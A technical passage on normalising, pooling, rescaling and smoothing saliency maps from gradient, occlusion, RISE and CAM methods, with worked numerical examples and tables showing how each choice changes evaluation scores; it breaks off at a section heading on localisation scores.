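Gradient methods return three values per pixel for a colour image, while an occlusion window or a Grad-CAM cell has only one. If a pixel gets +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, these values can be pooled into their sum (0), the sum of their absolute values (6) or their maximum (3). *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) lists two more options, the mean (0) and the root mean square (2.45). It warns that pooling can change the meaning of a map, because some of these formulas discard the sign.

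The natural way to combine the contributions of a pixel's three colours is to sum them. If red raises the output by 3 and green lowers it by 3, the pixel as a whole contributes nothing. Summing also preserves completeness, since the pixel values still add up to the difference in output. For plain gradients, both the sum and the largest absolute value are reasonable. The sum is the rate at which the output changes when all three colours brighten together, and the largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is the size of that rate for the most influential single colour. The sum is the closer match to an occlusion map, because occlusion covers all three colours at once.

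Recent papers differ on this. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) takes the signed sum, while *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) takes the largest absolute value for its plain gradient maps. The pixel above would be blank under the first rule and bright under the second.

Taking absolute values before summing gives 6, and taking them afterwards gives 0. The same choice arises inside CAM methods, which sum over feature maps instead of colours. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) added an absolute value to Grad-CAM before the sum. The resulting maps showed clear silhouettes of objects at every layer, but these had little to do with the class the maps were supposed to explain. Evidence for and against a class normally cancels in the sum, and the absolute value prevents that.

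### Negative values

After pooling, researchers commonly keep the sign, set negative values to zero (ReLU), or take absolute values. ReLU keeps only the evidence for the class. Absolute values keep the evidence both for and against it, so a pixel that counted strongly against the class looks the same as one that counted strongly for it.

Taking the ReLU or the absolute value makes sense only if zero means "no influence", but in a RISE map the neutral value is the average output, 1.25 in the four-pixel example. Both operations leave the RISE map, $(2.25, 1.75, 1, 1.25)$, unchanged because it has no negative values. Subtracting the average output first gives $(1, 0.5, -0.25, 0)$, which is exactly half of each pixel's contribution. The match is exact only because the network is linear, but the subtraction makes sense for any network and restores the signs needed for the other treatments.

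Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, move the zero point by subtracting the average score over all classes from the target class's score at each position of the last feature map. They keep only the positive part, so positions that support every class equally become zero. The map then shows support for the target class relative to the average across classes, so this step changes which output is being explained as well as normalising the values.

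How much the sign matters depends on the method. Yang and colleagues compared signed and absolute values on their planted triggers and found plain gradient methods largely insensitive to the choice. They suggest that these methods capture how strongly a pixel influences the output, regardless of direction. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) ranked pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs by absolute value and by the positive part alone. The gap between methods was narrower with absolute values. A benchmark that uses only absolute values can therefore miss a method's advantage in separating pixels that support the output from pixels that oppose it.

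### Outliers

A few pixels in a gradient map often have values far above the rest. Add a fifth pixel with a value of 100 to the contributions $(2, 1, -0.5, 0)$, take absolute values, and stretch the result to run from 0 to 1. The map becomes

$$(0.02,\ 0.01,\ 0.005,\ 0,\ 1)$$

On a colour scale with 256 steps, the pixel that contributes most of the original output is five steps from black. *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommended capping extreme values at the 99th percentile, and variants of that rule are still common. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) scales brain maps to the 99th percentile and cuts off higher values, while *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* uses the 99.5th.

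With a cap of 2, the five pixels become $(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 1)$. The first four are readable again, but the fifth now looks only as important as the first, although its value was fifty times as large. Capping is harmless in a picture if the caption mentions it, but in a score it can remove a real difference. It also breaks the completeness of integrated gradients.

A percentile cap also affects the families unequally. In a 224 by 224 map, the top 1% is about 500 pixels. If the software enlarges a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map by copying each value, each cell covers 1,024 pixels, or 2% of the image. The 99th percentile then equals the maximum, so the cap lowers the highest values in the gradient map but doesn't change the Grad-CAM map.

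Very low values cause the opposite problem. If the fifth pixel has a value of −20 and the map keeps its sign, rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 gives the pixel without influence a value of 0.91, close to that of the most important pixel. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports this effect in real class activation maps. A small region with very low values, visible as a black hole in the heatmap, brightened the whole background. Dividing by the maximum instead left the background dark.

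### Five ways to rescale

The table gives the usual formulas. $M_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $n$ is the number of pixels, $P_a$ and $P_b$ are a low and a high percentile, and $r_i$ is the rank of pixel $i$, with 1 for the smallest value.

| Rescaling | Formula | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | $\dfrac{M_i - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$ | order, relative size of the gaps between values | zero point, ratios between values, overall strength |
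| Division by the largest absolute value | $\dfrac{M_i}{\max_j \lvert M_j \rvert}$ | order, sign, zero point, ratios | overall strength |
| ReLU, then scaling to sum one | $\dfrac{\max(M_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(M_j, 0)}$ | ratios between positive values | all evidence against the class, overall strength |
| Percentile clipping | $\dfrac{\min(\max(M_i, P_a), P_b) - P_a}{P_b - P_a}$ | order and relative gaps between the two percentiles | differences beyond them; the zero point unless $P_a = 0$ |
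| Rank transform | $\dfrac{r_i - 1}{n - 1}$ | order | size of every difference, zero point |

Applied to the contributions from the four-pixel network, they give different pictures of the same explanation.

| Treatment | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Signed min-max | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Absolute value, then min-max | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
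| ReLU, then division by the maximum | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Division by the largest absolute value | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, then scaling to sum one | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed ranks | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ranks of absolute values | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Pixel 3 counts against the class and pixel 4 has no influence, so signed min-max puts pixel 4 higher, absolute values put pixel 3 higher, and ReLU ties them. Under signed min-max, the brightness of pixel 4 also depends on how negative pixel 3 is. If pixel 3 were −2 instead of −0.5, pixel 4 would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 even though its own contribution stayed the same.

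Min-max can also make two different maps identical. The two-pixel occlusion map was $(3, 3, -0.5, -0.5)$, where the negative values on the right are evidence against the class. Its absolute values are $(3, 3, 0.5, 0.5)$, which min-max turns into $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The Grad-CAM map, $(3, 3, 0, 0)$, also becomes $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The two maps would then appear to agree perfectly, even though occlusion found evidence against the class and Grad-CAM clipped it to zero.

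Min-max scaling divides by zero when a map is constant. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) restricts the formula to maps whose maximum and minimum differ. Software needs a similar rule, because Grad-CAM can return a map of zeros when every weighted sum is negative. Dropping those images without reporting it would make Grad-CAM look better than it is.

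Dividing by the largest absolute value is the safest default for maps with a meaningful zero, since it loses only the overall strength. RISE needs its average output subtracted first. Ranks are suitable when the question is only about order, and scaling the values to sum to one is suitable when the question is how the positive evidence is divided among regions.

### Rescaled maps still have different units

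Dividing the gradient-magnitude map $(0.5, 1, 2, 3)$ by its maximum gives $(0.17, 0.33, 0.67, 1)$, and dividing the contributions by their maximum gives $(1, 0.5, -0.25, 0)$. Pixel 2 has a value of 0.33 in the gradient map, which means that the output is a third as sensitive to it as to the most sensitive pixel. Its value of 0.5 in the contribution map means that it contributes half as much as the largest contributor. The difference of 0.17 between the two values doesn't measure anything, because one is a fraction of the maximum sensitivity and the other is a fraction of the maximum contribution.

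Multiplying the gradient by brightness converts it to units of output, which dividing by a constant can't do. If two maps are already in units of output, as one-pixel occlusion and integrated gradients are, it may be better not to rescale them. Another option is to divide both by the same number, such as the difference between the outputs for the image and the reference image. In the example that difference is 2.5, and the contributions become 80%, 40%, −20% and 0% of the change in output. Dividing by this difference fails when the two outputs are nearly equal, because the percentages become very large.

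### What separate scaling hides

Rescaling each map by its own values makes weak evidence look as bright as strong evidence. A network with an output of 0.025 and contributions of $(0.02, 0.01, -0.005, 0)$ would produce the same normalised map as the four-pixel network, whose contributions are a hundred times as large.

Scaling each map separately can hide large differences in strength. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, examined guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU. Other researchers had criticised it for producing almost the same map whichever class it explained. Gu and Tresp made one map per class for photographs containing objects of several classes. They reduced each map to two values, to see which pixels the method had filtered out, and found that nearly all pixels matched between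 any two maps of the same image. They then averaged the values of each unnormalised map and divided the difference between the two averages in each pair by the larger one. The results ranged from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, one map is on average five times as strong as the other, but the two would look alike in print because each has its own colour scale.

The result proves that normalisation hid a difference, but it is weaker evidence that the difference concerned the class. The two-valued comparison ignores variation among the remaining pixels, and one average may exceed another only because one logit is steeper.

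Gu and Tresp divide each class's map by its sum, subtract one map from the other and keep the positive part. They avoid dividing by the maximum because it is often an outlier. They also normalise red, green and blue separately. Otherwise, if one class's map had a much smaller share of its total in the red channel than the other's, the subtraction would erase all its red evidence.

This recovers class-specific pixels but can also mark pixels that are not class-specific. In the earlier example, the contributions were $(2, 1, -0.5, 0)$ for class A and $(2, 0, -0.5, 0)$ for class B. Subtracting the raw maps correctly marks pixel 2 as the only difference. After ReLU and scaling to sum to one, the maps are $(0.67, 0.33, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. A minus B still marks pixel 2, but B minus A marks pixel 1, which supports both classes equally. Pixel 1 has a larger share of B's map only because B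 has no other positive evidence. For maps in units of output, subtraction should therefore come before any rescaling.

A common scale keeps relative strength visible. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) divides by the largest value in a test set of 1,000 examples. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) computes its clipping percentiles over a whole set of maps. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) splits a map of image defects into components. Giving each component its own colour scale brings out detail, but only a common scale makes their magnitudes comparable. The same trade-off applies to saliency maps. A common scale works for comparing classes or images within one method, though if the weaker maps come out nearly black, the separately scaled versions should appear alongside. If methods have different units, differences between their maps on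 a common scale would reflect only the units.

### Rules in use in 2026

No standard has emerged for scaling saliency values. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes absolute values and applies min-max scaling to the maps of all thirteen methods in its benchmark. *Playing the Network Backward* also takes absolute values but divides by the maximum, and its description of the formula explicitly rules out min-max. Two other papers tested several scaling rules on the same maps, and the conclusions of both depended on the rule.

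In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) asked whether saliency maps from models that match pictures with text resemble human eye movements. People who hear "the boy will eat" look at the cake in a scene before anyone mentions it, and the researchers used 18 scenes to test whether the maps of four models shifted in the same way. When they normalised the scores with ReLU, the expected effect was statistically significant in all four models. It was significant in three when they instead shifted the scores so that the lowest became zero, in two with a softmax, and in none without normalisation. They chose ReLU for the main analysis because it worked best on these same 18 scenes, so the result of four out of four is probably optimistic.

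In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) compared maps of heart recordings with segments that cardiologists had marked in 20 cases. On standard recordings, integrated gradients overlapped best with the marked segments when the researchers used absolute values, while a related method, Gradient SHAP, overlapped best when they used positive values or signed min-max. Both gradient methods did best with absolute values, whereas LIME and another perturbation method did best with min-max. When the researchers projected the maps onto a three-dimensional model of the heart, the rank correlation with the cardiologists' marks was 0.22 for signed min-max (95% interval 0.11 to 0.29) and −0.07 for absolute values (−0.18 to 0.08). The sample is small, but these two intervals don't overlap.

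Dobiczek and colleagues report each method with the treatment that suited it. This is a fair way to choose a method for use if the treatment is chosen on different cases from those in the final test. Applying every treatment to every method and showing all the results is a clearer way to find out whether one method is better than another.

The next table applies the papers' rules to two maps from the four-pixel example. The results for *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* hold when no pixel exceeds the cap.

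| Paper | Rule | Gradient times input | Two-pixel occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | absolute value, min-max | (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| *Playing the Network Backward* | absolute value, division by the maximum | (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | (1, 1, 0.17, 0.17) |
| Dobiczek and colleagues, one of three variants | signed min-max | (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Shankar and colleagues | ReLU, scaling to sum one | (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
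| *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, signed version | cap at the 99.5th percentile, then scaling | (1, 0.5, −0.25, 0) | (1, 1, −0.17, −0.17) |

The first four rules all produce values between 0 and 1, so a reader who sees "normalised to [0, 1]" in a methods section can't tell which one the researchers used.

### Which scores depend on the choice

Normalisation matters only if it changes the score. Tests that remove pixels in order of importance use only the ranking, so multiplying a map by ten doesn't affect the result. An overlap score with a fixed threshold changes with almost any rescaling. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of segmentation scores, reports that min-max normalisation kept the order of the pixels but moved one type of prediction from last place to first at a threshold of 0.5.

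Some tests use the map's values directly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reviews Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the output falls. In the four-pixel network, the mask $(1, 0.5, 0, 0)$ leaves the output at 2.5. The same mask scaled to sum to one, $(0.67, 0.33, 0, 0)$, lowers it to 1.67.

Using the same rule for every map can reverse a ranking by energy share, which is the earlier grid score applied to any marked region. With the left half as the region, gradient times input scored 1 and RISE scored 0.64. After taking absolute values and applying min-max scaling, gradient times input scores 0.86, because the opposing pixel on the right now counts as positive. RISE scores 0.89, because min-max scaling removes most of its offset. Subtracting the average output from RISE instead gives both methods a score of 1.

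Sparseness measures how far a map concentrates its values in a few pixels, so it depends on the sizes of the values but not their positions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that scrambling a map into random speckle leaves such measures unchanged. Measures of roughness do change when a map is scrambled, but they also grow with the scale of its values. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) therefore centre each channel and divide it by its mean absolute value before adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

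In the table below, "energy share" counts only positive values, and "sparseness" is the Gini coefficient of the absolute values. Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation (which uses ranks) and structural similarity (which compares averages, variances and covariances in small windows) each compare two maps, and their entries assume that only one map changes. Min-max scaling shifts a map and then multiplies it, so the first two columns both apply. For division by the maximum or the sum, only the first column applies.

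| Score | Multiply by a positive number | Add a constant | Cap high values | Replace by ranks | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak location | same | same | ties at the cap | same | same if any value is positive | can change |
| Pixel-removal order | same | same | ties at the cap | same | ties at zero | can change |
| Overlap at a fixed positive threshold | can change | can change | same if the cap is above the threshold | can change | same | can change |
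| Energy share | same | can change | can change | can change | same | can change |
| Sparseness | same | can change | can change | without ties, depends only on the number of pixels | can change | same |
| Pearson correlation | same | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Spearman correlation | same | same | can change through ties | same | can change through ties | can change |
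| Structural similarity | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |

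## Matching resolution and texture

Two maps on the same scale can still look very different if one has 50,176 scores and the other has 49. Some tests give higher scores to fine-grained maps and others to smooth ones, regardless of what the maps explain. The matched track therefore needs a step that equalizes resolution, and each way of doing this has a drawback.

### From basic element to texture

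A map's texture depends on the size and shape of the units the method scores. Gradient methods score every pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels can differ sharply and the map looks grainy. Sliding-window occlusion gives one score to a whole square, which produces blocks. LIME colours each superpixel evenly, so its map shows the outlines of the segmentation. CAM methods compute a small grid and enlarge it, usually with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into a smooth blob.

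For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the counts are as follows.

| Method | Basic element | Separate scores | Pixels per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods, colours pooled | pixel | 50,176 | 1 |
| Occlusion, 16-pixel window moved by 8 | image window | 27 × 27 = 729 | 256, overlapping |
| Grad-CAM on a 14 by 14 grid | feature-map channel and position | 196 | 256 |
| Grad-CAM on a 7 by 7 grid | feature-map channel and position | 49 | 1,024 |

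Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid by a factor of 32 makes it cover the image but adds no new scores. Nishankar and colleagues found square blocks in their CAM maps, with edges exactly where the grid cells meet. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ produced the same blocks because both use the same grid.

Interpolation also moves value across borders. In the four-pixel example, Grad-CAM's cells are 3 and 0. Copying them gives $(3, 3, 0, 0)$, but bilinear interpolation with the usual alignment gives $(3, 2.25, 0.75, 0)$. The share of the map on the left half falls from 1 to 0.875, though the explanation hasn't changed. Rao and colleagues blame this effect for gradient methods' small errors at hidden layers in their test with disconnected photographs.

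Kim and colleagues scored their own method, SRD, at three resolutions, and their results show how much resolution can matter. SRD passes the class score backwards through the network, and stopping earlier gives a coarser map. On VGG16, every CAM method scored at least 0.167 on a faithfulness measure called Fidelity, and every competing method that works at pixel resolution scored at most 0.107. SRD scored 0.179 on a 7 by 7 grid, in line with the CAM methods, and 0.069 at pixel resolution, in line with the pixel-resolution methods. But it was more stable under small input changes at pixel resolution, scoring 0.099 compared with 0.595 on the 7 by 7 grid, where lower is better. The three versions also cover different amounts of the network, so resolution may not account for the whole difference.

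### Why a channel has no place in the image

Grad-CAM computes one weight, $\alpha_k$, for each feature map. The weight applies to a pattern such as fur wherever it occurs in the image, so it cannot be assigned to a particular pixel. The convolutional part of Zeiler and Fergus's network ended in 256 feature maps of 6 by 6, so Grad-CAM would compute 256 weights for that layer.

The method uses position only when it adds up the 256 weighted feature maps at each cell, which leaves 36 values. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the heatmap has the resolution of the chosen layer. Its native resolution is therefore 36 values, however many channels the layer has.

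The sum can also hide channels that cancel each other. Suppose two channels have the cells $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ and the weights 2 and −1. The map is $(0, 2)$, so the first cell is blank although both channels respond there. Channel scores, such as those from deleting channels one at a time, are comparable with an occlusion map only after this sum.

Gradient maps computed at a hidden layer also need to be enlarged. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) first averages them over channels. The maps from deeper layers look smoother, which the paper attributes to the smaller grids they come from.

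### Why pixel gradients look grainy

Part of the grain comes from the way networks shrink their feature maps. Herdt and colleagues give a small example. Take an image of 16 by 16 pixels that all equal 1, and slide over it the filter

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

in steps of two pixels, so that the positions don't overlap. The gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every two-by-two block and −1 for the fourth. The image is uniform, but its gradient map is a regular pattern of dots.

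In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine grain to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so sends the whole gradient back to one position. When they replaced max-pooling with averaging in a ResNet50, the grain diminished. Grain also built up from layer to layer in a similar way in an untrained network, which suggests that it comes from the architecture rather than training.

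Muzellec and colleagues call this grain noise, because a gradient without it predicted small changes in the output almost as well as the full gradient did. That conclusion depends on which changes one makes to the input. In the example from Herdt and colleagues, averaging each block gives 0.5 everywhere, yet brightening only the fourth pixel of a block lowers the output. The averaged map is correct for blocks that brighten evenly, but predicting the effect of changing a single pixel requires the grainy map.

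To remove the pattern, Herdt and colleagues change the network instead of blurring the map. They replace the layers that skip positions with newly trained ones that don't. The maps became smoother, and the accuracy of a ResNet34 on ImageNet fell only from 73.29% to 73.12%. However, the maps now explain a slightly different network. For DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, scores from inserting pixels in order of importance improved by about 2% on average, while scores from deleting them became about 12% worse.

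### Averaging down to the coarsest grid

The simplest way to match resolution is to reduce every map to the coarsest grid in the comparison. If one method produces a 7 by 7 map, a 224 by 224 map can be reduced to the same grid by averaging or summing each block of 1,024 pixels. When the blocks are equal in size, the average and the sum differ only by a constant factor, but the sum preserves completeness.

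*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) divides each map into 49 squares and averages the values in each square before checking whether the highest values fall on the marked parts of an image. Its own method gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so without this averaging no single point would have the highest value.

As with colour channels, the contributions have to keep their signs until after pooling. If pixel 4 of the example rises from 0 to 1/6, its contribution becomes 0.5, which cancels the −0.5 of pixel 3, and the contributions are $(2, 1, -0.5, 0.5)$. The table shows them pooled into two halves.

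| Treatment before summing | Left half | Right half | Left half's share of the positive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Absolute value | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Hiding the right half doesn't change the output, which matches its signed sum of zero. Summing absolute values instead gives the right half a third of the left half's importance, because absolute values can't cancel. The signed sums also equal the two-pixel occlusion map and the Grad-CAM map, so all three methods now agree, as they should in a linear network.

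For the gradient, pooling absolute values instead of signed ones reverses the ranking of the two halves. The signed gradient is $(0.5, 1, -2, 3)$, which pools to $(1.5, 1)$, while its absolute values pool to $(1.5, 5)$. The first pair gives the change in output when both pixels of a half brighten by one unit together. The second sums sensitivities that would partly cancel if the pixels changed together. Neither pair gives contributions, because pooling changes a map's resolution but not its units.

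Pooling can raise a localisation score without any change in the method. Before pooling, the left half holds 3 of the 3.5 units of positive value, a score of 0.86. Pooling raises the score to 1, because negative values on the right cancel the positive value there and the score ignores any negative remainder. Pooling also reduces the left half to a single value, which no longer shows that pixel 1 contributed twice as much as pixel 2.

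### Summing within shared regions

A grid cuts through objects, so some researchers pool within regions that follow the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses blocks of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16, sets of 64 or 256 superpixels, and, for brain scans, an anatomical atlas with 95 regions. Superpixels and atlas regions have visible outlines or names, so their results are easier to discuss than those for numbered grid cells.

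Blocks give the maps the same resolution only if they are at least as large as the coarsest map's cells. A 16×16-pixel block covers a quarter of a 32×32-pixel CAM cell, so four blocks share one CAM score, while a gradient map has 256 scores in each block.

Region borders that cross a cell also cause errors. If one region is pixel 1 and the other is pixels 2 to 4, the contributions of the original four pixels sum to 2 and 0.5, but the Grad-CAM map, $(3, 3, 0, 0)$, sums to 3 in both regions. The map's sums are equal because copying a cell's value spreads it evenly over pixels that contributed unequally.

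When regions differ in size, a sum favours large ones and an average favours small ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, used a compromise when ranking regions that might match a phrase:

$$f(R) = \frac{S_R}{A_R^{\gamma}}$$

Here $S_R$ is the sum of the map's values in region $R$, and $A_R$ is the region's area. The formula gives the sum when $\gamma = 0$ and the average when $\gamma = 1$. They tuned $\gamma$ for each method. On one set of regions the best value was 0.75 for CAM and 0.5 for the gradient, so a fixed rule would have suited one method better than the other.

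### A margin around the target

Another option is to change the target instead of the map. In the pointing game, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the right class. Their CAM maps had only 7 cells along the shorter side of the image, which was 224 pixels, so they enlarged every target by a margin of 15 pixels. That is about half the width of a 32-pixel cell, which is roughly the farthest a peak at the centre of the correct cell can be from the evidence in either direction.

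The margin doesn't change the maps, but it makes small targets much easier to hit, even for methods that don't need the margin. A 20 by 20 pixel object becomes a 50 by 50 pixel target, with more than six times the area.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the gradient maps, blurring them slightly. With both adjustments, CAM and the plain gradient were almost equally accurate on the GoogLeNet network. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, CAM was right in 80.8% of cases and the gradient in 79.3%. On the harder COCO dataset, CAM was right in 41.6% and the gradient in 42.6%.

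### Gaussian smoothing

Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, with nearby pixels counting most. It works like pooling without fixed borders, and positive and negative values cancel in the same way. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) uses the term for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad runs the network again for every copy, while blurring a finished map requires no further runs.

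Rao and colleagues blurred the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input and repeated their test on grids of four photographs. Their widest kernel was 257 pixels, with a standard deviation of a quarter of that, on images 448 pixels wide. On VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the pixels and smoothed with this kernel localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though integrated gradients explained the whole network. The rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores for individual images rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so after smoothing they tended to succeed and fail on the same images. The maps themselves could still differ, since two maps can have equal scores and mark different parts of a photograph.

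Rao and colleagues offer an explanation close to the pooling example. In a piecewise linear network, gradient times input sums to the output, apart from constant terms. If each part of the output depends on a small area of the image, the sum over that area is the area's contribution. Blurring the map approximates these local sums and separates positive and negative values into different regions before the score discards the negative ones.

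Rao and colleagues (2023) varied the kernel width. The table shows the same kind of correlation with Grad-CAM for two deeper networks.

| Kernel width | Integrated gradients, VGG19 | Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | Gradient times input, VGG19 | Gradient times input, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9 pixels | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 17 pixels | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
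| 33 pixels | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 65 pixels | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 129 pixels | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 257 pixels | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The correlation with Grad-CAM peaks at a width of 65 or 129 pixels, but localisation on VGG19 keeps improving up to 257, so the width that makes a method most similar to Grad-CAM is not the one that gives it the best localisation score.

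The last column also shows that smoothing fails on ResNets. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each channel and rescale the result. A feature with an activation of 2 in a channel that averages 3 becomes −1 after the subtraction. A positive weight in the next layer then gives it a negative contribution, and a constant term elsewhere in the network makes up the difference. Because the signs are so unreliable, adding up neighbouring values doesn't recover what an area contributed. Rao and colleagues checked this explanation by testing a VGG11 with batch normalisation added, and wider kernels didn't systematically improve gradient times input there either.

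Smoothing still improved integrated gradients on ResNet18, probably because the method's values add up to the difference between two outputs, in which constant terms cancel.

Simple blurring localised better than SmoothGrad in every case except gradient times input on ResNet18, even though Rao and colleagues used 15 noisy copies per image and the best noise level for SmoothGrad. Blurred maps did worse than the original maps on the disconnected photographs because blurring spreads values across the borders.

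### When coarseness loses the evidence

All these remedies make fine maps as coarse as the others, which is harmless only if the evidence covers a large area of the image. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the area is small. They trained classifiers, each to tell real photographs from the output of one image generator, such as a diffusion model. The signs of a generated image are often odd textures or broken contours. They then combined each classifier's accuracy with the typical strength of its saliency maps, and compared the result with how often people mistook the generator's images for real ones.

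With integrated gradients, the combined score correlated with human error at between −0.69 and −0.96 on four datasets. SmoothGrad and another gradient method also did well, but three CAM methods did not. The 7 by 7 CAM maps tended to mark the same central area regardless of which generator made the images. But on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, Ristori and colleagues judged the CAM maps "quite effective".

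Resolution is a plausible cause, but the study doesn't isolate it, because the CIFAR-10 classifier also had a different architecture. The strength measure is the median of a map's absolute values, so it is zero for any Grad-CAM map with more than half of its pixels clipped to zero, however well the map locates the flaw. The size of a cell in pixels also matters more here than the number of cells. On CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues used a network whose last grid was 4 by 4. That grid has fewer cells than a 7 by 7 grid, but each cell covers only 8 by 8 pixels.

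Moving a CAM method to an earlier layer gives it a finer grid. Early layers have 56 by 56 cells, but their maps are noisy and distinguish classes poorly, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes. The move also changes how much of the network the map explains, so the methods being compared no longer match in depth.

### Whether a smoothed map is still the same method

A defender of integrated gradients could object that blurring the map creates a new method, because integrated gradients gives a value of zero to any pixel the network doesn't use, and blurring breaks that guarantee. On this view, the blurred map's score, good or poor, can't be used to judge the unblurred map that most software produces.

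The objection is right that the scores apply to the smoothed versions, and Rao and colleagues give their smoothed versions separate names. But smoothing is already part of some of these methods. RISE enlarges its masks with soft edges, and the CAM method in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* blurs its grid before enlarging it. The matched track tests whether a gap between two methods persists once their textures are similar, and smoothed versions are suitable for that test. The native track still scores the unsmoothed map.

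Uneven tuning is a more serious problem. Muzellec and colleagues filter the fine grain out of the gradient, choosing the filter strength for each method and network that maximises a faithfulness score based on inserting and deleting pixels. On new images, filtering raised the score of integrated gradients on a ResNet50 from 0.24 to 0.31, level with Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.37. They didn't tune Grad-CAM or RISE in this way. Sliding-window occlusion scored only 0.20, so a map without fine grain doesn't necessarily score well.

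One way to avoid tuning the kernel is to derive it from the coarsest grid before seeing any scores. Copying a value across a 32-pixel cell spreads it with a standard deviation of $32/\sqrt{12}$, or about 9 pixels, so a Gaussian kernel with the same standard deviation gives a fair match. The 257-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of 64 pixels, while the last-layer cells of VGG11 are only 16 pixels wide. In their best result, Rao and colleagues therefore compare Grad-CAM with a considerably blurrier map.

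Any smoothed map should also be compared with a smoothed random map, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the blur. A simple way to do this is to shuffle the pixels of the original map, smooth the result with the same kernel and score it in the same way, repeating this with several shuffles. Shuffling keeps all the values and their signs and changes only their positions. For a CAM map, the cells should be shuffled before enlargement. Texture alone can change a score, as Muzellec and colleagues found when random maps with finer grain scored better on one common faithfulness measure, although none of them contained any information about the network.

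On a grid of four photographs, the shuffled control map has, by symmetry, an average of a quarter of its positive value in each photograph, whatever blur kernel is used. Blur alone therefore can't raise the average score on this grid, so the gain that Rao and colleagues report must come from where integrated gradients placed its values.

In ordinary photographs, smoothing can make even a random map highlight the subject. Suppose the map contains only positive values, as gradient magnitude does, and the software treats everything outside the image as zero. After shuffling and heavy smoothing, a pixel in the centre averages over a full neighbourhood, while one in a corner ends up about a quarter as bright. The random map becomes brightest near the middle, where photographers usually put their subject. Smoothing gives the gradient map the same advantage, so using an unsmoothed random map as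 the control would wrongly attribute that advantage to the gradient.

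## Scoring maps against marked image regions

Researchers often test saliency maps by comparing them with a hand-marked region, such as a box around a dog or the outline of a mole. Each of the usual scores favours maps of a certain shape, so the choice of score can determine which family of methods ranks highest. The scores also measure how well a map locates the object, even though the network may have relied on something else in the image.

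### Four localisation scores

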